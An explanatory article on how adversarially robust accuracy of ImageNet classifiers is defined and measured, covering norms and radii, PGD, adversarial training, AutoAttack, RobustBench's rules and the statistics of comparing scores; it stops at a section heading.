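# Adversarially robust accuracy on ImageNet: the records and how they are measured

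## What does robust accuracy on ImageNet measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", to a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can make an ordinary one mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that a person sees no change. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. *Robust accuracy* is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly both before and after an attacker searches for such alterations within a stated size limit. *Clean accuracy* is the percentage of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

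ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, is a standard dataset for measuring both. The best robust accuracy on it was about 29 percent in 2019. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 71.0 percent with a network of a billion parameters. The meaning of such a percentage depends on the images, the alterations the rules permit and how thoroughly the attacker searches for them.

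### The photographs

ImageNet-1K is the part of ImageNet used in an annual image recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. The 2012 version of the dataset, still in use, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. It also has 100,000 test images, but the organisers withheld their labels, and robustness researchers score models on validation images instead.

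The organisers collected candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things, and some classes, such as the 120 dog breeds, are hard to tell apart. A classifier therefore misclassifies some images even without an attacker. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice matches the label.

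### What the attacker knows and wants

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and ran an optimisation program to find the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, an early neural network for ImageNet, give it that label. They got AlexNet to label various photographs "ostrich" with changes that a viewer can hardly see. The average distortion across 64 examples was 0.0065 per colour value on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

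Random noise does far less harm than optimised changes. In tests on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

A robustness score needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. In the usual ImageNet test, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong label. The attacker is also "white-box", which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* terminology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines as having full knowledge of the system, including its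 architecture and training data. Few real attackers know that much. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption as cryptographers do, because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. They add that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one.

### Norms, radii and the meaning of 4/255

What the attacker may do comes down to a limit on size. Write δ for a perturbation, the list of changes δ₁, δ₂, … to all the colour values in an image. Researchers measure its size with one of three norms:

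- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the Euclidean length
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes

The radius, epsilon or ε, is the largest size that the threat model permits. For N images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f that returns a label, the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard, comes to this:

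robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An image counts as misclassified if even one permitted perturbation makes the classifier label it wrongly. Because the permitted perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses the L-infinity norm with ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157. An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 4 steps. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Croce and colleagues took this limit from earlier research, which had chosen it so that a photograph's true label should stay the same anywhere within it. Some limit is needed because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models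 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change every value by more than half the scale can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

Classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Even counting only whole steps of 1/255, an attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255 has nine options for a typical value. That gives 9 to the power 150,528 candidate images, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

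We can use the same count to convert between norms. If every value moves by 4/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. Wang and colleagues used the radii in the table, and current work still uses them. *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, a 2026 paper on training with labelled object parts, tests at the same three radii and adds L-infinity 8/255 as a harder case.

| Norm | Usual radius on ImageNet | Size of a 4/255 change to every value | Radius spread evenly over all values | Values the attacker could take from 0 to 1 |
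|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 4/255 | 4 steps each | none |
| L2 | 2 | about 6.1 | about 1.3 steps each | 4 |
| L1 | 75 | about 2,361 | about 0.13 steps each | 75 |

An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can change every value in the image very slightly, change about 16,000 values (11 percent) by the full 4/255, or change four values completely. None of the regions permitted under the three norms contains another, so robust accuracy under one norm cannot be converted into robust accuracy under another, even though the size of a single perturbation can.

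In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why changes this small matter. They started with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change increases the sum, which rises by ε × m × n in total, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 4/255 and 150,528 inputs, the increase is about 2,361 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

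A norm is still a crude measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can change many colour values by far more than 4/255, yet nobody would notice. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still defend it because it is precise enough to support careful work, and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. On that view, high robust accuracy is necessary for a model to be safe in use, but far from sufficient.

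### Finding perturbations, and training against them

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. For one image under the L-infinity norm, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from the photograph plus a random perturbation within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
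3. Move every value by a small step α in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then check whether the label has changed.

In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with θ for the network's weights and Π for the pulling back in step 4, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

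Wang and colleagues, for example, checked their models during development with 20 rounds and steps of 1/255. The older "fast gradient sign method", which Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool an ImageNet network, is a single round with α = ε that starts from the unaltered photograph.

Ordinary training gives no protection against searches of this kind. The model tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software include an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Its clean accuracy is 76.52 percent, but its robust accuracy at L-infinity 4/255 is 0.00 percent, because the attack changed the network's label for every image it had classified correctly.

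Adversarial training is the main remedy. Mądry and colleagues state it as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The trainer repeats this for each batch, computing new perturbations because the weights have changed.

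One reason to expect this to work is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation which implies that an adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks break its smoothness condition and PGD finds only approximate worst cases, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in their experiments.

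They also found that adversarial training needs a large enough network and a strong enough attack. Some small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. With larger radii, networks trained on single-step perturbations learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD. Both requirements add computing time, since every extra round of the attack means another pass through the network. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

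### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the radius, which is too many to test. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

A successful attack is conclusive, since anyone can feed the altered image to the classifier and see the wrong label. When an attack fails, either no harmful perturbation exists or the search missed one. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as robust, so it can only be equal to the true figure or too high. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that *no* attack works.

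Measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for harmful perturbations. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that reached a clean accuracy of 87.3 percent. At L-infinity 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1 percent against the single-step attack, 50.0 percent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent against twenty. Some defences unintentionally inflate the score through gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards harmful perturbations and PGD misses them even though they still exist.

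Proofs work from the other side. For some networks a verification program can establish that no perturbation within the radius changes the label of a given image, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. This is a lower bound, because an image without a proof may be safe all the same. Hence, for the same model, images and threat model:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

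The gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound from attacks can be large. Croce and colleagues left certified figures out of their benchmark because they are often well below the true robust accuracy, while good attacks usually come much closer to it. Proofs are also hard to obtain at ImageNet's scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven-layer networks, and its largest data set is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at a radius of only 1/255. An attack alone rarely establishes the true figure, but it does for the ordinary ResNet-50, because an upper bound of zero on the tested images means that its robust accuracy on them is exactly zero.

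Any robust accuracy above zero depends partly on the strength of the attack used to measure it. On ImageNet, PGD misses some adversarial examples, although Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust it. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and it ended at nearly the same loss every time, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores for public models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, once under PGD with 100 rounds and once under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. For eleven of these models, AutoAttack gave the lower score, by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points. This changed the ranking of some models. A WideResNet-50-2 (a wider relative of ResNet-50) led a small XCiT vision transformer by 48.4 to 46.0 percent under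 PGD, but trailed it by 42.4 to 43.1 percent under AutoAttack.

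## How does AutoAttack produce a robust accuracy figure?

AutoAttack scored those eleven models lower than PGD did because it runs four different attacks and counts the model as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds. Its settings stay the same for every model. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen released it in 2020, and both helped build RobustBench, the leaderboard that uses it as its standard test.

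### Why researchers needed a standard attack

In the early literature, the inventors of a defence usually tested it themselves. They could easily make mistakes with PGD, because the tester has to choose its step size, number of rounds, number of restarts and loss, and a poor choice inflates the defence's score.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed to resist a white-box attacker but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that misdirected attacks. Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines on testing a year later, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow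 the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defence.

To show that AutoAttack could fill the gap, its developers ran it on models from 35 papers. For 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image, AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure was lower than the published one in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. In the exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84 percent. The original paper had reported 52.81 percent using PGD with 200 rounds and 180 restarts, which takes far more computing than AutoAttack does.

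Some of these errors were large enough to reverse the ranking of defences. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at L-infinity 8/255 fell from the published 47.04 percent to 44.04 percent. The figure for a network from a 2019 paper on "bilateral adversarial training" fell from 66.9 to 26.93 percent. The published figures had ranked the newer network higher, although it was about 17 points less robust.

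The study tested one ImageNet model under the L-infinity norm, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a 2019 software library. Its published robust accuracy was 33.38 percent, but it scored 27.6 percent under AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images. On RobustBench's larger sample, the same model scores 29.22 percent, the 2019 starting point of the ImageNet record.

### A version of PGD that sets its own step size

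AutoAttack's first two attacks use Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. Croce and Hein developed it after finding that ordinary PGD stops making progress after a few rounds with most fixed step sizes. The best step size also varied from model to model.

For one image under the L-infinity norm, APGD works like this.

1. Begin with a step size η of 2ε. At the ImageNet radius of 4/255 this is 8/255, enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.
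2. In each round, take a PGD step, then mix it with the previous round's movement so that the search keeps some momentum.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the rounds since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the highest loss has not risen since.
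5. After each halving, return to the image with the highest loss and continue from there.

In the notation used earlier for PGD, steps 1 and 2 amount to

z = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓ L) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 rounds, and the spacing rule puts the checkpoints at rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch lets the search explore the permitted region with large steps, and the shorter later stretches let it refine the best image it has found. If the first seven checkpoints all trigger a halving, the step size falls from 8/255 to a sixteenth of 1/255.

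Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each the same number of rounds. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat all six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. APGD lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00 percent, compared with 54.84 percent for the PGD version that most often did best. Replacing the loss made a bigger difference, lowering APGD's average to 48.53 percent.

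### Why the choice of loss matters

A classifier first computes one score for each class, known as a logit. It then converts the logits z into probabilities, with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, they round the whole gradient to zero once it is small enough, and PGD then has no direction to follow.

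A network can get into this state by producing large logits. If the three highest logits for an image are 10 for the correct class, 7 for the runner-up and 5 for the next class, with the rest far behind, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 95 percent. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the ranking for any possible image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the runner-up's probability drops to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero, and the gradient vanishes.

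Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, and PGD hardly worked on it. When they divided the logits by a constant, which cannot change any predicted label, PGD gave a much lower robust accuracy.

Their remedy is the *difference-of-logits-ratio* (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the wrong classes, and the denominator rescales that gap. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same. In the example, it is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 5) = −0.6 before the change and −(1,000 − 700)/(1,000 − 500) = −0.6 after it. Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because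 the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly and is positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, uses the gap between the strongest rival and the correct class without dividing it. This avoids the flattening in the example but still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could make it fail too. On individual models, attacks using it gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than those using DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

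AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy. It then uses a *targeted* version of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the third-ranked class may be the target. With the original denominator, the loss would then equal −1 for every nearby image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered photograph, with 100 rounds for each. On the 2019 ImageNet ResNet-50, this left a robust accuracy of 27.7 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for the untargeted loss with five restarts. According to the software's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the switch to targeted attacks came in August 2020, partly because of data sets with many classes.

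### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas APGD searches for the highest loss within the radius. FAB succeeds if its perturbation fits within the radius. In each round, it approximates the boundary between two classes as flat, estimates the boundary's position from the gradients of the logits, and moves the image towards it. An untargeted search would need a gradient for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in every round, so AutoAttack again uses nine target classes, which keeps the amount of computation independent of the number of classes.

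The fourth attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues describe in *Square Attack* (2020), uses no gradients. It repeatedly picks a square at a random position, changes the colours inside it by about as much as the radius allows, and feeds the result to the classifier. If the output scores move closer to a misclassification, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it. AutoAttack allows 5,000 such queries per image. Because the attack relies only on the output scores, a model cannot stop it by having uninformative gradients.

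The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four models under each attack in Croce and Hein's study. The network by Pang and colleagues was trained with a replacement for the usual loss and without adversarial training. The network by Xiao and colleagues uses "k-Winners-Take-All" layers, which keep only the largest signals and set the rest to zero, so its output jumps abruptly as the image changes.

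| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.38 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
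| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the ImageNet model, targeted DLR breaks nearly every image that AutoAttack breaks, and the other three attacks together add only one more in 1,000. Less ordinary models are the reason to use four attacks. Cross-entropy barely lowers the accuracy of the network by Pang and colleagues, although DLR breaks it on every image. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB changes no correct labels, and Square Attack, the weakest of the four on ImageNet, is the most effective.

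Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, coming within 12 points of the best one on every model in the main comparison. Cross-entropy trailed the best attack by as much as 89 points. Croce and Hein describe the full set as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### From four attacks to one percentage

AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. It then runs APGD with cross-entropy on the rest, followed by targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that no earlier attack has caused the model to misclassify. This saves time without changing what the score means, because one successful perturbation is enough to count an image as not robust.

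In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues test a robust CIFAR-10 network on 50 images, using only APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the untargeted DLR loss. The network labels 46 of the images correctly before the attacks. APGD with cross-entropy makes it mislabel 19 of those, leaving 27, and APGD with DLR makes it mislabel one more. The robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52 percent. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images had given 58 percent.

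For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images, because testing all 50,000 would take too long. The sample adds a small statistical error to each score. One of the leaderboard's strongest entries is a 2023 model with the Swin-L architecture, a large vision transformer. Its clean accuracy is 78.92 percent and its robust accuracy 59.56 percent, and these percentages correspond to whole numbers of images:

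- 3,946 images have the correct label before the attack, and 1,054 do not.
- The four attacks between them break 968 of the 3,946.
- The remaining 2,978 images still have the correct label, and 2,978 / 5,000 = 59.56 percent.

The attacks succeed on about a quarter of the images that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is a share of all 5,000 images, so the model's 1,054 initial mistakes also lower it. A better attack could only reduce the 2,978 images still classified correctly, and each additional success would lower the score by 0.02 percentage points.

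Weak models take less time to test because few of their images reach the later attacks. Croce and colleagues tested an ImageNet ResNet-18, a small network with a robust accuracy of about 25 percent, in 1.6 hours on one graphics card.

### Gradient masking and the admission rules

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking can defeat them as it defeats PGD.

Rounding is the simplest example. Suppose a classifier rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before it processes the image. A tiny change to a value usually does not change the rounded value, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. But a change that crosses a rounding threshold shifts the rounded value by a whole level, and many such shifts together may change the label even though the gradient is zero.

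Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this kind of masking, which the defence's own design causes, *obfuscated gradients*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three types. A defence may "shatter" the gradient, so that it is missing or incorrect, as rounding does. It may randomise the gradient, or it may run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, until the gradient explodes or vanishes. RobustBench has an admission rule that corresponds roughly to each type.

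**Gradients with respect to the image must in general be non-zero.** This rule excludes classifiers that round their inputs. An attacker can often get past the rounding by replacing it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. But the attacker has to choose a suitable function for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues also say they know of no defence that achieves competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

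**The model must be deterministic.** Some defences add random noise or apply a random transformation before classifying an image, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein ran nine tests of randomised CIFAR-10 defences. They averaged 20 gradients per step in three tests but did not average in the other six, because randomness had little influence on those models. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

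Averaging is not always enough. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested a randomised combination of CIFAR-10 models that mask their gradients. Its accuracy was 90.8 percent under AutoAttack but 18.2 percent under an attack designed for it. The randomness also weakened Square Attack, because the output scores no longer reliably showed which changes helped. If a model's label for the same image can vary between runs, "still correct after the attack" also no longer has a single meaning.

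**The model must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.** Defense-GAN, for example, uses an image generator to search for a clean picture that resembles the input, and classifies that picture. To compute a gradient, an attacker would have to work backwards through every step of the search, which takes a lot of computation and may be impossible. Researchers usually test these defences with a hand-designed combination of losses.

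The rules also exclude some defences that may be sound, so a model's absence from RobustBench is not evidence that it is weak. Randomness can improve robustness, and some certified defences depend on it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage research in these directions, and they promise to relax them if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, they prefer dependable scores to a leaderboard open to every defence.

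To get a permanent place, a new entry must meet the three conditions and have a public paper. Its developers must also give the maintainers the trained weights, though they need not publish them. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily based on its developers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the score as unverified and can remove the entry if they never receive the weights.

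### Reading the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks each model and lists its paper, architecture and place of publication. It calls clean accuracy "standard accuracy". Another column shows whether the model trained on extra data, which tends to raise both clean and robust accuracy. A model trained on artificial images can still be marked "no" in that column, as the top CIFAR-10 entry is, although it trained on 300 million of them.

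RobustBench lists robust accuracy in two columns. One gives AutoAttack's result, and the other gives the *best known robust accuracy*, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. The lowest figure is called "best" because each evaluation gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the closest to it. RobustBench ranks models by this second figure. On the CIFAR-10 list, a model with an added component called MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28 percent. An attack adapted to that component reduced the model's accuracy to 73.10 percent, so it ranks second, behind a model at 73.71 percent.

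The remaining column shows when AutoAttack's result may be unreliable. An attacker who can use gradients should normally do at least as well as one who can only query the model. If Square Attack, which only queries the model, lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (ten images out of 5,000 on ImageNet) after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the gradients were probably misleading.

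Croce and colleagues based this test on their results for the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after the other attacks had run. When they gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. The test gives a warning only when Square Attack succeeds where the others fail, so it can't detect perturbations that all four attacks miss. Many older entries show "Unknown" in this column.

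Anyone with a stronger attack can submit the result through a form on the project's GitHub page. If the new figure is lower, it replaces the old one in the best-known column, and the AutoAttack score stays beside it. The maintainers say they would replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it using similar compute.

Outside results can change a score a lot or hardly at all. On the CIFAR-100 list, RobustBench credits an attack called MALT with lowering the top entry from 42.67 to 42.66 percent, a difference of one image in 10,000. On the CIFAR-10 list, the score of a defence called Stable Neural ODE dropped from 71.28 to 64.20 percent after evaluators ran APGD on the older network it was built from and tested the defence on the resulting images.

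## How much does a score depend on the test images and settings?

RobustBench reports accuracy to a hundredth of a percentage point, so a model can rank above another by getting one more image right. A different set of images might erase that lead. RobustBench scores every ImageNet model on the same 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The AutoAttack study used 1,000, as did *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ARES-Bench benchmark. Input image size, cropping and the attack also affect the score, sometimes by more than the gap between neighbouring models.

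### Sampling error

Suppose a model would keep the correct label under attack on a fraction p of an endless supply of similar photographs. In a random sample of n images, the measured fraction varies around p, and about 95 percent of samples fall within this margin:

95 percent margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model at 60 percent, p(1 − p) is 0.24.

- With 5,000 images, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 5,000) = 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. That is about 68 images.
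- With 1,000 images, it is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 1,000) = 0.0304, or 3.0 points. That is about 30 images.

All 50,000 validation images would bring the margin down to 0.4 points.

The margin covers only chance differences in which test images were selected, not adversarial examples that the attack misses. The calculation also assumes that developers did not use the test images to choose their model. Developers usually save many versions of a network during training, and keeping the one that does best on the test images would inflate its score. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) avoided this in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* by using 4,000 other images to choose among saved versions.

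### Comparing two models on the same images

Croce and colleagues publish model tables with the RobustBench software. The tables do not include the 71.0 percent model, and their top two entries are both Swin-L networks. These two have robust accuracies of 59.68 and 59.56 percent, or 2,984 and 2,978 images out of 5,000, a difference of six images.

The difference of six images is far smaller than the 68-image margin on either score, but that margin isn't quite the right one for comparing the models. Both were tested on the same photographs, so an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between them.

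Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

difference in robust accuracy = (b − c) / n

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b − c should fall within about 1.96 × √(b + c) of zero in 95 percent of samples. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, is based on this idea.

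Suppose the two Swin-L networks disagree on 500 images, which split 253 to 247. The margin of error on the difference is then 44 images, or 0.9 points. It would have been 1.9 points if each model had been tested on its own random 5,000 images. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison about twice as precise in this example, but a lead of six images could still easily be due to chance.

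A small lead could mean more if the two networks disagreed on very few images. If they disagreed on only six and the leader got all six right, a result that lopsided would have a 3 percent probability by chance. With eight disagreements split seven to one, the probability rises to 7 percent. Networks from two separate training runs almost certainly disagree on more than eight of the 5,000 images, so the scores are not good evidence that the first-placed model is more robust than the second.

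A larger lead between closely related models is easier to trust. The third entry, at 58.92 percent, adds the MeanSparse component to a Swin-L and got 32 fewer images right than the second. That gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if there were no more than about 266 images that one model got right and the other got wrong, which is plausible for two versions of one network. Checking this would require running both models again and saving the outcome for each image, because the leaderboard's result file for each model records only total accuracies.

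### The same models on two samples

Ten models have AutoAttack scores at L-infinity 4/255 from both RobustBench and ARES-Bench. The table lists them in order of robust accuracy, with scores in percent. The column for all 50,000 validation images gives clean accuracy from Liu and colleagues, who ran the attacks on a random 1,000 images to save computing time.

| Model | Clean, all 50,000 | Clean, RobustBench | Clean, ARES | Robust, RobustBench | Robust, ARES | Difference in robust accuracy |
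|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.7 | 78.92 | 79.7 | 59.56 | 62.3 | 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1 | 78.02 | 78.8 | 58.48 | 60.1 | 1.6 |
| Swin-B | 76.8 | 76.16 | 76.6 | 56.16 | 57.3 | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.1 | 76.02 | 77.2 | 55.82 | 56.8 | 1.0 |
| XCiT-L12 | 75.1 | 73.76 | 75.8 | 47.60 | 49.6 | 2.0 |
| XCiT-M12 | 74.1 | 74.04 | 75.3 | 45.24 | 47.0 | 1.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | 73.3 | 72.34 | 74.5 | 41.78 | 43.1 | 1.3 |
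| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.8 | 68.46 | 70.2 | 38.14 | 41.7 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.2 | 64.02 | 65.5 | 34.96 | 36.9 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.9 | 62.56 | 63.4 | 29.22 | 30.9 | 1.7 |

The two strongest models score differently on the two samples even with the same weights. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L weights from RobustBench and confirmed Liu and colleagues' figures on the same 1,000 images. Swin-L scores 59.56 percent on one sample and 62.3 percent on the other.

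Sampling error could account for these differences. For two independent samples of 5,000 and 1,000 images, the 95 percent margin on the difference is about 3.3 points at this level of accuracy. Nine of the ten differences fall within that margin, and the one for the WideResNet-50-2 falls just outside it.

All ten models score higher on the ARES sample, but these results are not independent, because an easier set of photographs would raise every model's score. The models' clean accuracies suggest that the ARES sample is easier. On average, they are about 0.8 points higher on the ARES sample than on the full validation set, and about 0.5 points lower on the RobustBench sample. Small differences in image preparation may also contribute.

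Switching from one sample of photographs to the other changed the ten models' scores by one to four points but not their order, although most of these models are further apart in score than the top two on the leaderboard.

Comparing scores from different samples can be misleading. The Swin-L is six images behind the leader on the photographs both models were tested on, even though its score of 62.3 percent is 2.6 points higher than the leader's 59.68.

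### Larger images under the three norms

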